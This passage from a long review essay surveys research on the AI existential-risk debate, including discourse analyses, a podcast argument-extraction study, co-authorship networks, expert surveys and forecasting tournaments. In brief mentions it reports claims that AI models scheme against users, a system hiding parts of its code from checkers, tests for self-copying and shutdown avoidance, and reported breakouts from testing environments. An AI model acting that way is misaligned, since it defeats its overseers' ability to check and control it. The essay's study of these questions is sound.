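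### The charge of insularity

Transformer criticises the AI safety community as a small group of people who live, work and socialise together and can mistake agreement for truth. It cites researchers who studied claims that AI models scheme against their users and found that most of the papers behind these claims came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The researchers compared this work to studies of ape language some fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did. They said that such a serious claim needed better evidence, but did not say that scheming was impossible.

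Transformer discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the field it was criticising. The article suggests that the community tolerates more criticism than the word "insular" implies.

Safety researchers can reply that they built their own institutions because universities wouldn't accept them. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Formal publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewers in computer science are overworked and unpaid, and some now have ChatGPT do their reviews. On the forums, anyone can read a paper for free on the day it appears, often with a detailed argument about it underneath.

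Much safety research appears in ordinary academic venues. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 97 percent were published at machine learning or language-processing venues. This weakens the claim that the field avoids review, but hardly any of these papers are about catastrophic risk. Most are about how models work inside, how to break them or how to train them to behave. The argument that AI could end human control, which critics most want to see tested, has appeared mainly on forums and in books. Only about one percent of the papers study people, so the published research also offers little evidence about how institutions would cope with a dangerous system.

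The reply is therefore a better answer to the charge of secrecy than to the charge of groupthink. Anyone can criticise a forum post, but the people most likely to find its hidden assumptions don't read the forum. Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in academic venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

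AI companies are much more closed. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Both spoke anonymously. If they are right, OpenAI made it harder for its own scientists to publish bad news, which a company would not do if it thought fear sold its products.

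### Accelerationists and sceptics

Researchers have spent far less time among people who dismiss the danger. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for concern and discussing their replies. Such interviews can show how people respond to a case they may never have heard, but not how they talk about it among themselves. Sun has observed accelerationists at parties and conferences. Sam Kriss's *Child's Play* (2026), a report in Harper's, portrays Roy Lee, founder of Cluely, as a member of a "possibly permanent overclass". It is lively journalism, but Lee is too unusual to be treated as typical.

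No study like Ahmed's follows a student into a venture capital firm, Nvidia's lobbying office or the AI ethics community, which makes the comparison between the two sides unfair. Outsiders know which books safety researchers read, whom they date and who pays them, so their beliefs look like products of their surroundings. Nobody has described the sceptics' surroundings in the same detail, so their beliefs can look like plain good sense. But ethics researchers also have favourite books, conferences and special issues, and Andreessen's staff presumably know which opinions are welcome at the firm.

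## What studies of texts and co-authorship show

Accelerationists publish as freely as the people they call doomers, so researchers can compare the two sides through their texts. Some researchers read a few texts closely and ask whose interests they serve, and their findings are mostly about interests and power. Others use computers to break down hundreds of arguments and identify where the speakers disagree, and they mostly find disagreement about what AI will do. Much of this difference in findings comes from the questions the researchers ask.

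### Reading texts for power

Critical discourse analysis is a family of methods for studying how people use language to gain or keep power. An analyst chooses some texts and asks what the writers take for granted, whose views they include and what they leave out. Analysts do this because they think talk about a technology affects how people fund, regulate and build it. For example, a minister who thinks of AI as a runaway intelligence will hire different advisers from one who thinks of it as faulty software.

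Some critics of extinction warnings take their standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished two ways of using language. In communicative action, people try to understand each other and accept the better argument. People engaged in strategic action try to get their way by other means, such as invoking authority or concealing their aims. A speaker in communicative action implicitly promises that a claim is true, sincere, and right by norms the listener can accept, and the listener may challenge any of these promises.

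Critics who have applied this test to extinction warnings say the warnings fail on all three counts. They call the warnings untrue because human intelligence depends on a body and a life among other people, which no computer has. They question the speakers' sincerity because Altman, for example, warned of extinction while building the technology and lobbying to weaken European rules on it. They also object that the warnings rest on Western liberal and utilitarian ideas that much of the world has never agreed to.

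The argument about truth is the weakest. Like Seymour's claim that AI models have no real goals, it doesn't settle whether AI models are dangerous. On sincerity, the critics concede that they can't know what speakers believe and that some probably mean what they say. Their evidence is that companies gain from the warnings, which makes this a motive argument in philosophical language. The objection about norms raises a fair question about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, but a warning can be true even if the people at risk had no say in it.

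Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) were more even-handed in *The Stories We Govern By*. They studied what the scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls sociotechnical imaginaries, shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. They chose one manifesto-like text from each of three rival groups and asked of each what future it describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how much people can still change.

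MIRI warns that superintelligence will wipe out humanity unless governments agree on a way to halt its development. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen promises growing abundance, perhaps even in space, as long as regulators keep out of the way. DAIR, Gebru's institute, envisions in its research philosophy technology that marginalised communities help to design and are free to refuse. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their own remedy. They think this narrows the choices policymakers consider, and would prefer regulators to monitor how AI systems behave in use and adjust the rules as they learn.

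Calling all this determinism stretches the word, since a doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. Whether MIRI is dogmatic or accurate depends on whether its forecast is right, which nobody can learn from studying its prose. Hardly anyone hedges in a manifesto, and one text can't represent a whole camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but they say they can't explain how the ideas reached lawmakers, and the drafters may never have read a manifesto.

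### Eighty-one peer-reviewed papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tested the expectation that academic journals contain more careful arguments than manifestos do. In September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". The search returned 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers on other subjects left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

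They found many bold claims with little support. Many papers treated human intelligence as a score for machines to beat. A considerable share linked the loss of control to machine consciousness or sentience, often assuming that these would simply appear as algorithms improved. Precise-looking probabilities were common. One paper speculated that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the chance of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. There were exceptions, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would hold back runaway improvement.

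Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to dangers policymakers should put first. Their criticism of the papers is useful because anyone can check it without guessing at motives. But a poor argument for a danger doesn't make the danger unlikely. Bareis and colleagues also say that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, so they would need further evidence to call the scenarios implausible.

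The sample probably makes the case for concern look weaker than it is. Searching for phrases like "human extinction" finds papers by philosophers and futurists, but it probably misses those by engineers who test whether a model resists being switched off and never mention extinction. The sample also leaves out the forums and books where safety researchers have made their main argument. Bareis and colleagues mostly use words such as "many" rather than counts, so readers can't tell how common each fault is. They have published the list of papers, however, so someone else could count.

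They also write that Andreessen helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking, but he is one of that agenda's fiercest opponents. An analyst looking for the powerful people behind an idea can mistake its opponents for supporters.

### Taking arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where opposing arguments diverge, without considering who gains from them. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and critics of AI, usually for two or three hours, so his guests have time to explain their views.

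Language models did most of the reading. Two models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. They summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then rebuilt each argument as premises leading to a conclusion. When an argument needed a premise that the guest had not stated, the models added it. They sorted the premises into five types.

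The table gives an example of each type, taken from three guests: Andreessen, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave the interview. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who works on AI safety. The percentages are for the debate on existential risk, and those in the last row are what remains after the other four types are subtracted.

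| Type of premise | What it asserts | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
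| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A term covers certain things | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | About 5.5% | About 4% |

To find disagreements, the models paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones. This gave 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 excluding those where both conclusions came from the same guest. The models classified 7,526 pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions.

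Next they looked for the premises that clashed. A disagreement counts as a root if it doesn't depend on any other. The models tested this by predicting whether a second dispute would disappear if the speakers settled the first. If so, the second is derivative.

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal claims or forecasts. Facts made up nearly 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements, and guests also disagreed over values less often than they raised them. They mostly agreed about what AI is like now but disagreed about what it will do and why. The 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are not independent. When Koçak and colleagues repeatedly resampled the conclusions to allow for this, causal disputes still exceeded their expected share by roughly 6 to 17 percentage points.

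Disputes over forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs, but no more than their expected share in the debate about AI and human relationships, where values seemed to matter more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that such companions can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her results, but he preferred real human contact. That debate produced only 265 contradictory pairs, and the apparent excess of disputes over values could be due to chance.

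### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. He expects engineers to build systems about as smart as a cat first and to add guardrails as they work up from there. Engineers made turbojets safe in a similar way, by refining designs for decades without a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI, which would let people use good systems against rogue ones.

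Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion. To guarantee its safety, programmers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it completely free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code somewhere else, where nobody could check them. And if a failure caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it and try again.

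The models found seven disagreements between the two men and marked three as roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable. The third, which the models classed as factual, is about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. In the models' analysis, the other four disputes, including the one about the turbojet and perpetual motion, all follow from the forecast.

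Koçak and colleagues say that this reduces a confusing argument to three questions that people can research, and that values are not the problem because both men regard extinction as unacceptable. This is largely convincing, but the models' analysis seems incomplete. A person could believe both that the risks are manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, as most people do about jet engines. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about how much proof of safety to demand before building something that might kill everyone, which is partly a question of values. Yampolskiy could accept LeCun's entire timetable and still want a guarantee of permanent safety, so at least some of the four "derivative" disputes look like root disagreements.

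Two doctoral students checked part of the models' work by extracting the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then examining the models' versions. They passed 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. With an earlier version of the system, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains from the same summaries. But the models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check those against the interviews. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models labeled conclusions as clashing and disputes as roots. The percentages in the table depend on those steps, and the LeCun example suggests that people should check them too.

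### Why one method finds power and the other finds forecasts

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone argues as they do. Their method assumes that speakers are trying to be coherent, but not that they are honest. None of their five types of premise covers interests or power, so the models could not have identified a guest as protecting his employer. If LeCun's real reason for calm had been his job at Meta, the models would still have recorded his argument about turbojets.

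A critic applying Habermas's standards can fault a speaker for insincerity or for appealing to the wrong norms, but those standards don't assess how likely a forecast is. A critic who asks whose interests a number serves will see little difference between a carefully reasoned estimate of 10 percent and a wild guess of 10 percent.

Koçak and colleagues anticipated the objection that speakers had conflicting values but left them unstated. Guests did leave about 42 percent of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their factual ones. The researchers reply that the models supplied these missing premises, and that a separate project in which forecasters with opposing views argued for months also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes. This reply works for values that speakers think too obvious to mention, but not for motives they are hiding, because the models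 add only what an argument needs to make sense.

The method also handles arguments about priorities badly. The models compared Ng's conclusion that talk about controlling AGI distracts from immediate problems, such as job losses, with the economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no different in kind from past changes. They classified the two conclusions as conflicting but found no conflicting premises. Krugman was talking about how fast jobs are disappearing, and Ng about which problems deserve attention. Much of the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety communities is about what deserves attention, so this method may miss some of it.

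The main weakness of critical reading is that it is hard to prove wrong. A critic can call a company's warnings of disaster hype and its reassurances an attempt to avoid regulation. Analysts could make their readings testable by making predictions, for instance that a company's warnings will increase before it raises money and fade when legislators propose binding rules. They could also ask readers from opposing camps to judge the same texts without knowing who wrote them.

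A researcher could apply argument extraction to everything Altman has said since 2015 and see which premises he stopped using as OpenAI grew. If his reasons changed when his interests did, and no new evidence had appeared in between, that would be a much better sign of motive than a single speech. The same test would work on LeCun's statements from before and after his time at Meta.

The podcast study has a minor result about motive. Across all the AI risks discussed, guests from industry were less likely than other guests to be pessimistic. This is some evidence against the idea that people in the industry spread fear to sell AI, since a popular technology podcast would be a good place to do so. But the result doesn't show that these guests were hiding their fears, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to work in the industry.

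### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are by looking at who researchers wrote papers with, rather than what they said. They started with over 100,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with lists of safety and ethics keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers. They placed each author on a scale from safety to ethics based on the keywords in their papers, then linked co-authors in a network. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

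They measured homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same camp, and found it was 83.1 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share to expect by chance. If 90 percent of authors were in one camp and everyone chose co-authors at random, 82 percent of links would still fall within a camp (0.9² + 0.1²).

Roytburg and Miller report that their result is well above chance but don't give the chance level. Their other figures imply that safety researchers account for about 55 percent of the link ends and ethics researchers for 45 percent, so random pairing would put just over 50 percent of links within a camp (0.55² + 0.45²). The observed figure is about two-thirds of the way from that level to complete separation.

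The true gap is probably smaller, because a paper's keywords count towards the labels of all its authors. Co-authors therefore tend to end up in the same camp, and a comparison with random labels doesn't allow for this. More than half of the authors in the network also matched keywords from both lists, so many don't fit neatly into either camp.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, since 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two camps. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still about 53 percent. Most of the concentration therefore exists because a few researchers have very many co-authors, whatever their subject. Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide, showing a real but modest gap. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared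 with 21.5 percent under random labels.

A shortage of joint papers also doesn't show that the two groups dislike or ignore each other. People with different training who work on different problems rarely write together, and co-authorship data don't record who reads whom.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Injustice and facial recognition are typical terms in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and adversarial attacks are typical in the safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing it, but safety researchers almost never do. Only safety researchers have taken up monitoring the written reasoning of AI models.

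The two groups also share several problems, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both want AI systems whose decisions people can understand. Ethics researchers want this so that people can hold someone to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want it to help prevent failures. The abstracts have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose sound the same.

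This research did not cover funding or social life, so it can't explain why people with so many problems in common seldom write papers together. Their disagreement about whether anyone will build uncontrollable AI may be part of the reason, but they could work together on better benchmarks without settling it.

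## Surveys of AI experts and forecasters

People who publish manifestos or appear on podcasts about AI are self-selected, and most AI researchers do neither. Surveys can reach some of these quieter researchers and test whether belief in catastrophe correlates with expertise, profession or knowledge of the arguments. But the results depend heavily on who replies and on the exact wording of the questions.

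### A median of 5 percent

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. A journalist could honestly report either figure, but the two would give readers quite different impressions.

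Grace and colleagues report that, across differently worded questions, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent still put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5 percent or more. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is above the median, and it covers only ten years, whereas the main AI Impacts question had no deadline.

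Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. He called such vague notions a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. The article also notes that AI Impacts has received money from an effective altruist fund. A funder could influence which questions the group asks, but the researchers surveyed gave their own answers. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously.

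These results are now old. In July 2025 Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* By January 2026 the AI Impacts blog had published a defence of its methods but no new results.

Other researchers later asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got answers of about 10 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this number, their answers should not be counted as additional expert opinions.

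### What worries researchers most

In April 2026 Nature reported on a larger survey with seemingly different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

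The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Asking people for their greatest worry shows their priorities, not how likely they think each outcome is. The categories also separate people with similar fears, since another 4 percent worried most about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Karanam did most of the sorting and thinks the answers correct the media's fixation on extinction, but she accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

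The answers were also nearly two years old when Nature covered them, because O'Donovan and colleagues ran the survey in June and July 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and some of the researchers may now answer differently.

Where researchers work seems to make little difference to whether they worry most about existential risk or alignment. Karanam found that about 3 percent did, both in universities and in industry. Expectations about the technology matter more. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype, by 10 percent to 2. Company researchers were also somewhat more likely than others to worry about hype, and to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This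 is the opposite of what one would expect if working for an AI company made people spread fear.

O'Donovan and colleagues take the wide range of worries as support for the idea behind MacKenzie's certainty trough, that people closest to a technology are less certain about it. But researchers who were each completely certain about a different danger would have given the same range of answers. To test the trough, someone would have to ask each person how sure they are.

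AI researchers appear to like AI more than other scientists do. In the 2024 survey, 87 percent said its benefits match or outweigh its risks. In a different Nature poll of 1,907 scientists, 48 percent felt negative about AI and 30 percent positive, according to BizPac Review (2026). The questions and dates differ, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Five questions about catastrophe

Survey results can depend more on how catastrophe is defined than on which experts are asked. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments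 carried on as they were. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent.

Here "catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so the result is not directly comparable to a 5 percent chance of extinction at any time, even though it sounds far more alarming. An expert who expected an extremely expensive cyberattack and one who expected a plague could give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had different harms in mind.

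The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a panel of experts regularly since June 2025. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI disasters of different sizes were. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability as 62 percent for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The general public's median was 35 percent. The experts' median probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

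| Source | What people had to judge | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Their single greatest worry about AI | None | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
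| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Survey organisers sometimes misread their own questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. They had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same number. Readers pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording.

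### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event on extinction are presumably more worried about it than most. Surveys of experts can have the same selection problem, though less obviously.

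A survey can overstate concern about AI catastrophe if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried. Because they care more about the subject, 30 percent of them reply, compared with 15 percent of the other 800. The organisers receive 60 replies from worried researchers and 120 from the rest, so they report that 33 percent of researchers are worried, when the true figure is 20 percent. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't correct the error, because the proportions would stay the same, but it would make the result look more reliable.

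Selection bias can also go the other way, since people who are tired of hearing about extinction may be keen to say so. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which appears to count everyone who began the survey. The final data include 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Even so, selection is unlikely to have hidden a widespread fear of extinction. If researchers whose greatest worry was extinction had been half as likely as others to reply, their true share would still be under 7 percent.

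### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether people who dismiss the danger are familiar with the case for it. Most were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew terms from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

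The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Some 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The low response rate alone probably doesn't explain this majority, because if people who agreed were twice as likely to reply as those who didn't, the true figure would still be about 64 percent. But the result is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Since 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think catastrophe is unlikely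 but that somebody should work on it.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. For instance, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this term well, 15 percent thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

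Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Krueger reached much the same conclusion from his years among machine-learning researchers. But scepticism could also be the reason people don't know the research. People who are already worried read about the danger and pick up its vocabulary, while someone who thinks the subject is nonsense has little reason to learn it.

The survey can't settle which reading is right, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers, who know the terms and worry a great deal, could have produced part of that correlation by themselves. Experts may also know the idea without knowing the term. About half of them expected advanced AI to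 develop drives for self-preservation, although most of them didn't know the name of the theory that predicts this.

Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

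### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has given sceptics much longer to consider the case. Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and experts on various threats to humanity. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

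The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and of human extinction at 6 percent. Superforecasters put the same risks at 9 and 1 percent, respectively.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

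The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The concerned group's estimate changed far more in percentage points, but both estimates changed by a fifth in proportion. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates.

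Ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain this gap, because by the end each group could summarise them well. The sceptics knew the case for worrying and still put the risk at about one in 800. Field's experts, by contrast, may include many people who would worry if they knew more.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. For each crux, the institute compared sceptics with concerned participants in pairs and calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap for the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

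Sceptics generally wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before they believed the theory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced breakouts from testing environments, which are the sort of evidence the sceptics asked for. But a system can get out of a test more easily than it can survive on the open internet while people try to shut it down.

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In their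 podcast study, Koçak and colleagues also traced most of the dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics in this project therefore thought the danger was real but slow, which would leave people time to do something about it.

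Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about how large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Such arguments about the future usually fail, but the assumption of slow change also fails whenever something really new happens.

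Social influences may matter too. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. One reader of the institute's summary argued that safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. That is a fair point, but superforecasters may also have a stake, since their reputations rest on methods that tend to favour gradual change.

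### How the forecasts have fared

Participants in the 2022 tournament also made short-term predictions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. The forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

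Over all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Predicting AI's progress, such as when it will win a mathematics medal, takes a different skill from predicting whether it will kill anyone. The results therefore don't show that the people who worried more about AI were right.

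In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of the institute's expert panelists about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. Murphy and colleagues report a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. They also found wide disagreement, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance above 81 percent and another quarter putting it below 30 percent. For 2030, Bazir reports a median of 20 percent.

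In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. A model nearly reached that level before the survey closed, when METR measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a separate survey about 2025, forecasters' combined prediction was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

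Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists on the panel. All four groups mostly expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Open Philanthropy helped pay for this research too, so if it wanted experts to endorse the companies' most dramatic claims, it did not get that result.

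The experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact only modestly. In spring 2026 their median date for AGI was still 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They thought a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about five times as likely if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. If they are underestimating the pace again, the risk by their own reasoning is closer to 10 percent than to 2 percent.

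## Public opinion and trust in AI developers

Most people haven't spent eight weeks arguing about AI catastrophe, as the institute's forecasters did, so their opinion of the danger probably depends more on whom they trust. Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and most say they don't trust the people who run AI companies. The distrust may be causing the worry, but the reverse is just as plausible.

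### How worried Americans are

Quinnipiac University released its national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, or 73 percent in all.

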